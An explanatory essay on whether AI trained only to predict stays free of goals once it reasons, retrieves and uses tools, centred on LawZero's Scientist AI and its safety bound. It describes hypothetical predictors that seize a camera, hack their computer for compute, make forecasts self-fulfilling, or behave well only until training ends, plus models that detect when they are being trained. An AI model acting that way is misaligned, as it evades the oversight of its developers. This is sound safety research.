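# Does internal reasoning weaken the safety case for AI trained only to predict?

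## Prediction-only training and the case for its safety

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities or continues a piece of text, and its developers judge it by how well its output matches the facts or the data. In prediction-only training, developers score only accuracy. Large language models start out this way, with a neural network learning to guess what comes next in an enormous body of text. Chat assistants then go through further training, in which developers reward whole answers that human raters liked or that solved a task.

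Some researchers hold that a system which skipped those further stages would have no goals of its own, so it could become very capable at forecasting, science or medicine without the risks that come with a capable agent. This idea took shape when people pictured a predictor as a box that takes in a question and returns an answer. Before answering, current systems write pages of intermediate text, look things up, run programs and correct their own drafts. It is unclear how much of the original argument applies to them.

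### How prediction is scored

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. If the document reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The program then changes each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would lower the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

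The network's guess never changes the training text. If the network puts most of its probability on "Lyon" where the text has "Paris", its next guess is still based on the text with "Paris", so no guess can make later guesses easier.

Developers can score yes-or-no forecasts with the same formula. For example, a weather forecaster might think rain has a 70% chance. The table compares four probabilities the forecaster might announce. The middle column gives the expected log loss. The last column gives the expected penalty under a rule that looks just as reasonable, where the penalty is one minus the probability placed on whatever happened. Lower is better in both columns.

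| Announced chance of rain | Log loss | One minus the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.304 |

Under log loss the forecaster does best by announcing 70%. Under the other rule it pays to exaggerate, all the way up to certainty. The general reason takes one line. If the forecaster's real estimate is p and the announced one is q, the expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which has its only minimum at q = p. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule: reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. (A forecast of a bank run can help to cause one, which is a case of performative prediction.)

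The same arithmetic applies to a network at the start of training, which has no private opinion to report or hide, if we treat the 70% as a frequency. If 70 of 100 training examples that the network cannot tell apart ended in rain, any output other than 70% scores worse over those examples, so training moves the output towards 70%.

### The argument in four premises

The most formal version of the safety case comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, leads the team behind it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Without the mathematics, and put broadly enough to cover predictors other than the one they propose, the argument goes like this:

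1. **Fixed data.** The score depends only on how predictions match data that developers collected beforehand.
2. **No reward for effects.** Nothing in training rewards, penalises or selects a model because of what its answers bring about in the world.
3. **Honesty is optimal.** The best possible score belongs to the predictor that gives the probabilities the evidence supports.
4. **No source of aims.** Training therefore has no reason to produce a model with aims about the world.

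Developers can largely secure the first two premises by how they set up training. The second is stricter than it looks, because Bengio and colleagues apply it to the score, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions. A company that released three versions and kept the one whose forecasts proved most accurate would break this premise, because forecasts can come true by influencing events. Developers may put observations made after release into a new dataset for a later training run, but may not feed them back into the current one. Training that meets these conditions is consequence-invariant.

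The third premise rests on the proper scoring rule. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if its data is limited or its starting assumptions are bad. A text predictor is also honest only about the text. If seven in ten documents on some question repeat a myth, the network minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 70%. This is one reason LawZero's Scientist AI design trains on statements labeled as either facts or only somebody's claims.

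The fourth premise does not follow from the other three as strictly as the word "therefore" suggests. Training could produce aims even if nothing in it favors them. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), point out that historical data contain no cases in which the predictor's own answer changed the outcome. Two networks can thus fit the data equally well but behave differently after release, one ignoring the effects of its predictions and the other considering those effects when it chooses what to predict. They call the first kind consequence-blind. Consequence-invariance is a property of the training rather than the trained model, so the safety case needs some argument that consequence-invariant training produces a consequence-blind model.

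There are at least two attempts to bridge that gap. The first appeals to simplicity. Rubi and Johannes observe that a network that reports its estimates only has to compute them, while a network that maximises its score has to compute the same estimates and then work out what to announce. This extra step does not improve the score during training, because under a proper scoring rule both networks announce the same number. The second appeals to rarity. Bengio and colleagues argue that bringing about a difficult, harmful outcome takes many coordinated errors, and that very few possible predictors would make exactly those errors. They also argue that a search finds such rare predictors only when it receives a signal that it is getting closer, which consequence-invariant training does not provide.

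Neither argument proves that aims will not appear. The LawZero theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor, assuming training does not favour dangerous ones for some incidental reason. Despite their simplicity argument, Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody yet knows how to train for it. The fourth premise is best read as a bet about what training tends to produce, and it may well be a good bet for a network that goes straight from question to answer.

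### From oracles and tools to trained networks

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote that people kept reinventing the idea that an AI built only to answer questions would not need goals. He argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that such a system "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it would have to plan what knowledge to acquire and pick its answer out of a vast space of possible ones. His objection already concerned what happens between question and answer, years before any system wrote out its reasoning.

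Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied such systems as "Oracle AI", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They reviewed methods for controlling one and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of system. In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought that people discussing oracles were picturing an agent trapped in a box, and asked why there had to be an agent at all.

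Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can follow or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anybody. In general, a tool uses existing data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity and then shows people the calculation, whereas an agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. Critics objected that a powerful tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe, pre-approved ways to get more, and can otherwise suggest that people collect more. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reclassified the tool as a planning oracle, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that tools come under pressure to become agents.

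Karnofsky was relying on how programmers write ordinary software, with one step that ranks the options and another that acts on the ranking. They can leave out the second step. Nobody writes the steps inside a trained neural network. Once language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown how much a network could learn from predicting text, the question became which steps training would produce inside it.

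Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, hoped for a predictor whose model of the world would contain no "me". People would ask it for the most probable story in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer, and take the cure from the story. A commenter objected that a system often predicts better if it represents its own influence on events, and that nobody knew how to train one that didn't. Byrnes conceded that one of the examples in the post was wrong. In a footnote that is more relevant to reasoning systems, Byrnes accepted that something would have to direct the predictor's attention to where extra accuracy was needed, and guessed that programmers could write that mechanism by hand, whereas today's models learn much of it in training.

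LawZero's current work shares Karnofsky's aim but builds the safeguard into the training rather than the code. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but prefer no outcome. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and propose limiting the first two while pursuing the third.

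### What reasoning adds

Suppose a predictor is asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March. A simple predictor outputs a number, say 62%. A reasoning predictor might first write notes (a chain of thought) about inflation and past decisions. It might also search for the minutes of the last meeting, call a program to fit a trend, and then reread its draft and revise the number. Anything the system does between question and answer is an inner step, and these four kinds (written thoughts, retrieval, tool calls and self-review) raise problems for different parts of the safety argument.

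Retrieval affects the premise of fixed data because the system fetches documents that were not in the collection developers assembled, and its own search terms determine which ones it gets. These may include news coverage of its earlier forecasts. Karnofsky's short list of approved actions would help, but the hundreds of queries a system might make for one question are far harder for people to review than a list of sources.

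Tool calls make it harder to defend the second premise, that nothing rewards effects. Unlike using a calculator, sending a message or running code on a shared machine changes the world. If developers score the answer that comes after the call, training can reinforce whatever the call did to make that answer score well. Bengio and colleagues accept tool use only where it reduces error on the current question and the result comes back purely as information. They say their argument does not cover a predictor trained through live interaction, with feedback from the consequences.

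Self-review creates a difficulty for the third premise. A proper scoring rule gives honest predictions the best expected score when they are scored against the facts. A review step adds a second standard, the model's own verdict on its draft. If training rewards drafts for passing review, the best draft is the one most likely to pass, which may not be well calibrated. How much this matters depends on whether the facts still ultimately determine the score.

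Chains of thought weaken the fourth premise, probably more than any other item on the list weakens the premise it challenges. The data contain outcomes but, for most questions, no record of the right thoughts. When only the final prediction is scored, training can reward a thought only for the answer it leads to. Training then does reward the system for producing text because of that text's effects. The effect is only a better answer, a few seconds later and inside the same system. Still, the claim that prediction-only training never selects anything for its consequences is no longer quite true, and its defenders have to say which consequences count.

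### Three things that "goal-directed" can mean

A goal-directed disposition is a stable tendency to choose outputs because of the effects they will have. When applied to a predictor, the phrase can mean three different things, and people who argue about whether predictors have goals often use it in different senses.

In the mildest sense, a system is goal-directed if it works towards an accurate answer to the present question. A system that drops an unpromising line of thought and starts another is goal-directed in this sense, and so is a chess program. Hardly anyone denies that a reasoning predictor would be too, since its reasoning would otherwise be useless.

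A predictor might also work towards accurate answers in the future. According to Rubi and Johannes, a system that maximised its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever face would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones, while a system that minimised its total error would benefit from few questions or none. Either would have a reason to give a slightly worse answer today if that answer steered people towards more convenient questions tomorrow. A myopic predictor would not make this trade, because it optimises only the score of its present prediction. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic predictors by default, but say that current methods can neither guarantee myopia nor check for it. Even a myopic predictor could favour an answer that helps to make itself true.

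Finally, a predictor might work towards some state of the world, such as a high oil price or its own continued operation. Critics of oracles mostly fear this, and a predictor that cares about its future accuracy can end up doing it. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model could most reliably achieve perfect accuracy by seizing the camera, feeding it a blank image forever, and keeping anyone from interfering.

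The dispute is over whether the first kind of goal-directedness grows into the other two. According to the LessWrong post, it would. A general predictor constantly makes small choices about which inputs to attend to, which computations to do first, and whether to keep thinking or answer now, and training has tuned all of these choices for accuracy. If the system later becomes able to get more computing power by breaking into the machine it runs on, using that ability to improve accuracy looks like the natural extension of those choices.

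A commenter on the post replied that training would push the other way. A network that worsens its present answer to benefit later ones immediately incurs a higher loss, and when the data are fixed, no later gain makes up for it. The post's defender answered that a clever enough system would behave perfectly until training was over. The commenter agreed that this was possible, but said the same was true of a system that behaves perfectly and then crashes, and that somebody still has to explain why training would produce the schemer in particular. That exchange was about predictors in general. Written reasoning gives the defender's side something it lacked, a place where training openly rewards steps for the results they lead to. It also gives the commenter's side a text that people can read.

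There are three views on this question. Bengio and colleagues hold that a predictor can reason at any length and remain safe, as long as no part of its training, including the training of its inner steps, rewards the effects of its released answers. Others, following a remark Yudkowsky made in 2008, expect that training thoughts to be useful produces a general planner that will plan beyond the current question. A third group thinks the worrying goals are those of the people whose writing the model predicts, so a long chain of thought mainly gives an imitated person more room to scheme.

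## The view that reasoning is safe if training ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues argue that long reasoning is compatible with safety. They also expect written-out reasoning to make a predictor safer, because a misleading answer then has to rest on a chain of statements that people can read and the system itself must score.

The design comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents that learn by trial and error for reward. They compared such an agent to a bear trained with fish. A cub learns tricks to get the fish, but a grown bear can take them from the trainer. Similarly, a capable agent may get the most reward by seizing control of whatever provides it.

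Bengio sees the same flaw in older plans for oracles. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that earlier researchers had expected developers to reward an oracle for all the good predictions it would ever make. An oracle trained this way would have a reason to sacrifice accuracy today for accuracy later. The Scientist AI would instead learn only to explain past data.

The 2025 design combined a world model that generated theories of cause and effect with an inference machine that used those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 version, an Explainer does roughly the first job and a Predictor the second.

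### The target of training

The Predictor takes a statement that is either true or false and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and an output of 0.05. The input can also include conditions, so the general form is Q(y | x), the Predictor's probability for statement y given statement x.

Training pushes these numbers towards a Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing the data. The reasoner starts with a huge collection of causal models, each a set of rules for how some facts bring about others. It gives each model a starting weight (the prior), which is larger for models with shorter descriptions. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that model, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Its answer to any question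 is the average of the models' answers under the new weights.

For example, suppose there are only two models of a drug, and they start with equal weight. In one, 80% of patients recover, and in the other, 50% do. If eight of the first ten patients recover, the weight of the first model rises to 87%, and the probability that the next patient recovers is 0.87 × 80% + 0.13 × 50%, or about 76%.

The prior and the data determine one right answer to every question, leaving no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. The posterior also provides no built-in incentive to learn more. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over both and does not look for an experiment that would decide between them.

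Nobody can compute this posterior for realistic questions, so a neural network has to approximate it. Any hidden aim would have to be part of the approximation's errors, and the safety argument is about those errors. Bengio and colleagues accept any training objective, J, that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. They also require developers to rewrite the training text before training, so that most of it records who claimed what.

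### How the Explainer reasons

The Predictor can answer immediately, which the paper compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" thinking. For slower, "System 2" reasoning, it uses the Explainer, a second learned model that proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor, not the Explainer, scores each statement for truth, and then averages over the possibilities.

For example, the question might be whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and the Explainer might propose the statement "inflation fell in February". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 60%, and gives a rate cut a probability of 80% if inflation fell and 35% if it did not, the overall probability of a cut is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 62%. With many intermediate statements, the system can't go through every combination, so it averages the results from a sample of them.

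This differs from an ordinary chain of thought because the probabilities apply to claims, rather than to the words a model produces one after another. The 2025 paper points out that the probability of a whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before. An argument with three steps at 90% each therefore has a probability of 73%, even if it reads well.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for training rather than a finished algorithm. Put together, one round would go roughly like this:

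1. The training program picks a record from the fixed dataset, such as "On 3 March a newspaper reported that the bank would cut rates."
2. The Explainer proposes statements that could account for the record. One of them must be the claim itself, "the bank will cut rates".
3. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the program draws truth values accordingly.
4. With those values filled in, the Predictor gives a probability for the record.
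5. The program adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit the record better and agree better with one another.

The newspaper report existed before training began, so nothing in the Predictor's reasoning can change it. Training rewards a reasoning step only if it helps the Predictor assign the report a higher probability or fits better with the Predictor's other answers. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

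How the Explainer itself learns is much less clear. The paper describes it as a trained model that proposes the statements most relevant to a question, but gives no loss for it. The 2025 paper suggested building the system's probabilistic machinery on generative flow networks (GFlowNets). These learn to produce each candidate with a frequency proportional to its reward, so an explanation with twice the reward would come up twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead tends to settle on whatever scores highest. For any learned part that chooses tool calls, Bengio and colleagues say success should mean an improvement in J. Presumably the same standard applies to thoughts. If so, training selects thoughts only for improving the explanation of a fixed record.

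Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer, which they call the generator, may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator then judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

The comparison with a proof system would be exact if the Predictor were perfectly consistent. By the laws of probability, a consistent Predictor gives a rate cut the same probability, say 62%, whether the Explainer splits the question by inflation, by unemployment or by something irrelevant. Real networks are not that consistent. If splitting by inflation gives 62% and splitting by unemployment gives 48%, the Explainer can move the answer by 14 points through its choice of split. A verifier in a proof system checks each step by a fixed rule, but the Predictor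 is a trained network with errors of its own. Training penalises such disagreements, so the Explainer's influence should shrink as the Predictor improves. Still, the claim that only the Predictor has to be neutral is true only to the extent that the Predictor is already good.

### What training may not reward

The rule that gives this view its name forbids the training objective, the update procedure and the choice among saved versions from favouring or disfavouring a Predictor because of the effects of its released answers, whether those effects are "realized, predicted, or desired". Because the rule covers predicted effects, keeping a system away from the real world during training is not enough to satisfy it. Training also may not reward the system for effects that it, or a simulation, predicts its answers will have.

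The danger is that a predictor might act to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Training on a fixed dataset never rewards this, because the outcomes are already recorded. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of publishing its own forecast, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

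Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Let σ be a shuffle of the ways the world could go that leaves the past unchanged and replaces each future with one of equal prior probability. For example, σ could swap heads and tails for every coin not yet tossed. Let σQ be the Predictor Q with its answers relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, the two Predictors get the same score, J(σQ) = J(Q), and an update from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as one from Q to Q′. A procedure that favoured Predictors for making coins land heads would fail this test because its scores would change after the swap.

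In the paper's example of what this symmetry prevents, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, but is never below 25% or above 75%. A scheming forecaster could steer the number to +50 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 50 and "down" whenever it was above. A Predictor with the mirror symmetry can't do this, because any pull it exerts towards +50 must come with an equal pull towards −50. It could still hold the number near zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

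The argument has other acknowledged limits. A shuffle can't change anything that the past already settles, so the rule doesn't constrain such things. Outsiders would find it very hard to check the property from a system's answers, and the exact relation between the plain-language rule and the mathematical one is still an open question. Most importantly, the symmetry applies only to the training. Even a freshly initialised network makes lopsided errors, and training takes time to remove them, so a separate argument is needed to show that the leftover errors are unlikely to add up to something harmful.

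### The bound on dangerous Predictors

In that argument, the designers first define what counts as dangerous by naming a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code (the scaffold) queries the Predictor for the probability of that harm with and without the release. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

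A Predictor is dangerous if, despite this guardrail, its answers together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an increase of 0.1 would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.1 in 10,000. The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous Predictor has to underestimate harm in its forecasts, and has to do so repeatedly if the harm is ambitious.

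In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio used the board game Go to show how rare such coordinated errors might be. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves, a random player has a 0.01^100, or 10^−200, chance of playing well throughout. Go programs still find winning strategies because they learn from wins and losses, the kind of signal that consequence-invariant training is supposed to exclude.

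The theorem combines rarity and the missing signal into a single bound. At any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell.

- **R_shell** measures rarity. Sort all the networks that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands, so that the networks in a band have about the same loss. Some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
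- **C_bad** measures how much training can spoil that rarity. It is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction within any band.

If at most one network in a trillion is dangerous at every level of loss, and training makes dangerous networks at most a thousand times more common, then the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. The proof limits the dangerous share in each band of loss and then adds up the bands, which takes a few lines of algebra.

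The bound holds at every step of training, even if the network never reaches the perfect posterior. The paper also gives a simpler fallback argument in case C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, which has no aims, so the danger should vanish in the limit. Both results require the honest posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail, and it may not be, because small effects can accumulate across answers. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects simply add up, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The paper leaves the posterior's safety to be checked or assumed for each deployment.

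Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad, but the proof of the theorem does not use it. The proof does not treat the Explainer separately either, since the theorem represents a Predictor as a table of questions and answers, however much reasoning went into each answer. The theorem therefore covers reasoning systems without modification. But any effect of training the thoughts then has to be accounted for in C_bad, and the paper does not analyze that effect separately. If rewarding useful thoughts makes dangerous Predictors more common, the theorem remains true but the bound gets weaker.

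### A worked case

An appendix to the paper calculates how rare dangerous Predictors are in an idealised geometry. The honest posterior is the centre of a sphere, and the Predictors in one loss band are points on its surface. The direction from the centre to a point shows which answers deviate from the posterior. As an example, there might be 1,000 independent ways to be wrong, 10 of which matter for the harm. A Predictor's harm score is the share of its total squared error that falls in those 10 directions. The average score is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and a Predictor is assumed to be dangerous when its score reaches 0.1.

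Write d for the 1,000 dimensions, r for the average score and v for the threshold. The lemma says that the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)).

The first term of D is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.230, and the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.086. So D is 0.144, and multiplying by 500 gives about 72. The dangerous fraction is at most e^−72, or roughly 4 in 10^32.

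The full bound adds three corrections to the exponent, for the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, any bias in how the network starts out, and accidental help from training. If each correction were 10, the bound would still be e^−42. The number of dimensions matters more. With 100 dimensions and one harmful direction, the average score is the same but the bound is only e^−7.2, or about 1 in 1,400. Bengio and colleagues expect the real number of dimensions to be astronomically large, because they count roughly one for every question the Predictor could face. That count seems too high, because a network computes all its answers from the same weights and so can't be wrong about each question independently.

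The argument so far assumes that errors of the same size raise the loss equally in every direction. In a real network, some errors raise the loss much less than others, and a Predictor can drift a long way in those directions while staying in the same loss band. The paper acknowledges that the exponent "can collapse if harm-relevant deviations align with high-volume flat directions". The table shows how quickly this happens. It keeps the numbers of the worked case but makes errors in the 10 harmful directions raise the loss less, which stretches the sphere in those directions.

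| Cost of a harmful error, relative to others | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| The same | e^−72 |
| One half | e^−23, about 1 in 8 billion |
| One fifth | e^−2.6, about 1 in 14 |
| One eleventh | no limit at all |

At one eleventh, the typical Predictor in the band already sits at the danger threshold.

Harmful errors probably add little to the training loss, because serious harms are rare and the expected log-loss penalty for misjudging rare events is small. A forecaster that predicts 90% when the evidence supports 70% raises its expected loss by 0.154. Predicting 0.5% when the evidence supports 2% raises it by 0.013, about a twelfth as much, even though the two errors are nearly the same size in log-odds, the unit the paper uses to define danger.

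Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy by requiring training to give "non-negligible" weight to the questions used in the guardrail. Developers could give these questions a great deal of weight. Training would then heavily penalize harmful errors again, at least for the harms that somebody anticipated. The weight needed depends on the shape of the loss in an actual network, which nobody has measured for this design.

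### Assumptions behind the bound

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The central assumption is that dangerous Predictors are rare. LawZero gives structural reasons for this assumption but says that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice.

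R_shell concerns randomly initialised networks that happen, without any training, to predict as well as a trained one. Nobody will ever draw one by chance, so intuitions about random networks don't help much. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. But unlike an ordinary random network, one that predicts as well as a frontier model would have a great deal of machinery inside, and the dispute is about what fraction of such networks contains something dangerous.

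The paper's most vivid illustration also assumes independence. In it, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the designated harm occurs only if the Predictor misjudges 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The paper cautions that this number is only illustrative and that its theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks tend to make the same mistake everywhere for the same reason. If a Predictor has learned that warm, agreeable messages are harmless, that one error could lead it to misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the relevant fraction might be closer to one in a hundred. Such an error needs no hidden aim. It may be what the paper means by an honest mistake, which it leaves out of scope, although its definition of a dangerous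 Predictor depends only on the effect and would include it.

A second gap concerns what the Explainer can't express. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the general problem of getting a model to report what its internal workings represent when its training data only show what people say. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to reason in ordinary sentences, and that the probabilities of those sentences feed directly into the answer. A hidden strategy would then either show up in the explanations or force the Predictor into many coordinated errors, which the rarity argument covers. They accept that the network's weights could contain beliefs that no sentence captures, and that the problem is only partly solved. Finding a strategy in the explanations also requires the system to write out its reasoning, which it doesn't do if a developer saves money by letting the Predictor answer guardrail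 questions at once.

Words could also gradually change their meaning inside the system, so that a statement like "this action is safe" comes to stand for something else. Asked in 2025 which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio pointed to this risk and said it was impossible to rule out completely. The defence is that the system has to use the same words to account for paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, so a private meaning would fit the data worse. Bengio also suggested tests that compare the system's use of words with that of an ordinary language model.

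Another objection is that a system which never acts can't learn what causes what. Observation alone often fails to show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. This matters for safety because the theorem assesses harm using the posterior's predictions, not actual outcomes. Bengio replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what followed, so the system can learn from experiments it did not run. People could also build an agent on top of the Predictor to choose new experiments, with the guardrail checking each one. The first answer is good wherever somebody has already run the right experiment. The second relies on an agent built around the Predictor, and the theorem doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

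The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, interacting Predictors, or data chosen to steer the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already conceded that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

### Experiments

The paper reports no trained Scientist AI. LawZero's research page listed none in late November 2026 either, but the page is incomplete and also omits the safety paper. It does list an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence of a text, the researchers disturbed its internal activity, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. All the models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes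 switch off parts of a model's activity during training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect from its own internal activity when it is in training. That would remove one obstacle to a system that behaves well only until training ends, but it gives no reason to think that consequence-invariant training would produce such a system.

Bengio described two planned comparisons to 80,000 Hours before the paper came out. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would take a large existing model and continue its training with the new objective, measuring deception along the way. The second would produce a far more capable system, but Bengio said that the mathematical guarantee applies only to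 training from scratch. LawZero has also found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their makers had tuned them to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective itself reduces ability.

These comparisons could show that the method makes models more honest, but they would not measure either factor in the bound. To measure those, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks, grouping them by loss, and having testers search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little because the testers might have missed them. They also suggest checking whether any information available to the training process, such as the size of the updates, predicts which networks in a group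 are dangerous. If something does, training could be favouring those networks by accident, and C_bad may be large.

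## The view that training thoughts for accuracy produces planners

LawZero's bound allows for training that makes dangerous predictors more common, but Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much training the thoughts would contribute. Other researchers expect it to contribute a lot, because they think a system that has learned to think usefully about hard questions has learned to plan, and that nothing limits its planning to its own thoughts.

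### From inner choices to outside options

Lauro Langosco made this argument in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, posted on LessWrong on 15 April 2022. A consequentialist here is a system that compares a wide range of actions by how well they serve its objective, without ruling any out in advance. Langosco wrote the post as an exercise in proposing a safe predictor, finding a way for it to go wrong, patching the proposal and trying again.

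The exercise starts with the model that might seize the camera whose output it is supposed to predict. One fix is to score each prediction as if nobody had received it, so the model gains nothing by influencing people through its answer. But computing an answer is also a physical process, and some computations might interfere with the machine that runs them. The next fix is to train a network on a fixed dataset and never act on its outputs during training. The network would then get no practice at manipulating people or breaking out of computers, so training would have no such behaviour to reinforce.

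Langosco answers this patch with the argument from inner choices:

1. Hard predictions require choices about what to attend to, what to compute first and when to stop.
2. Training adjusts these choices until they serve accuracy.
3. In a difficult and varied domain, one general way of choosing beats a pile of special tricks, so training favours it.
4. A capable predictor will be able to work out that its computer can be hacked and that more computing power would improve its answers.
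5. The natural way to extend its general way of choosing is to treat the hack like any other useful option, and take it.

Langosco grants that the conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, since a predictor could be very general without being a consequentialist. Langosco presents the conclusion in the post as the default assumption, and says in the comments that it is much less certain than a theorem.

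The argument starts with how a reasoning system divides its thinking time. Suppose a predictor has two questions and time for one long chain of thought. On the easy question, thinking longer would raise its probability for the right answer from 90% to 92%, which cuts the log loss by 0.022. On the hard question, thinking longer would raise it from 50% to 70%, which cuts the loss by 0.336, about 15 times as much. Training that scores only the final predictions will teach the system to spend its time on the hard question. To do so, the system has to estimate how much a line of thought will help before pursuing it, which is already a small piece of planning that no programmer wrote.

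### Why choosing pays

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why developers keep giving systems more of these choices. Within a single computation, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and what to fetch from an external memory. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from and how large a correction to make. It can also choose what new data to gather, by requesting the data it would learn most from or by running experiments. Branwen cites improvements from choice at each of these levels.

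A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it must learn the temperature at which a component fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree. If the test temperatures are random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks them itself, it can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about 10. For problems like this one, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random and log(1/ε) when the system chooses them, where ε is the acceptable error. Branwen also points to the Go program AlphaGo, which began by predicting human moves and went from professional to superhuman strength only once it could play against itself.

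Branwen adds an almost trivial proof that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting helps should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. Commercial pressure also favors agents. If human approval takes up half the time of every decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, so the obvious next way to save time is to remove the human approval.

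This is a real disadvantage for LawZero's design. A predictor that averages over its theories and never seeks the experiment that would decide between them is limited to the 1,000 tests, unless people or a separate agent choose better ones. But the essay supports only the early steps of Langosco's argument. It gives good reasons to think that choosing improves prediction, but much less reason to think that a system that chooses well at one level will start choosing at another. Language models already select which earlier words to weigh most heavily, in layer after layer, and nobody has found that this mechanism leads them to seek experiments on their own. The systems in Branwen's examples could make the further choices because developers had given them the means.

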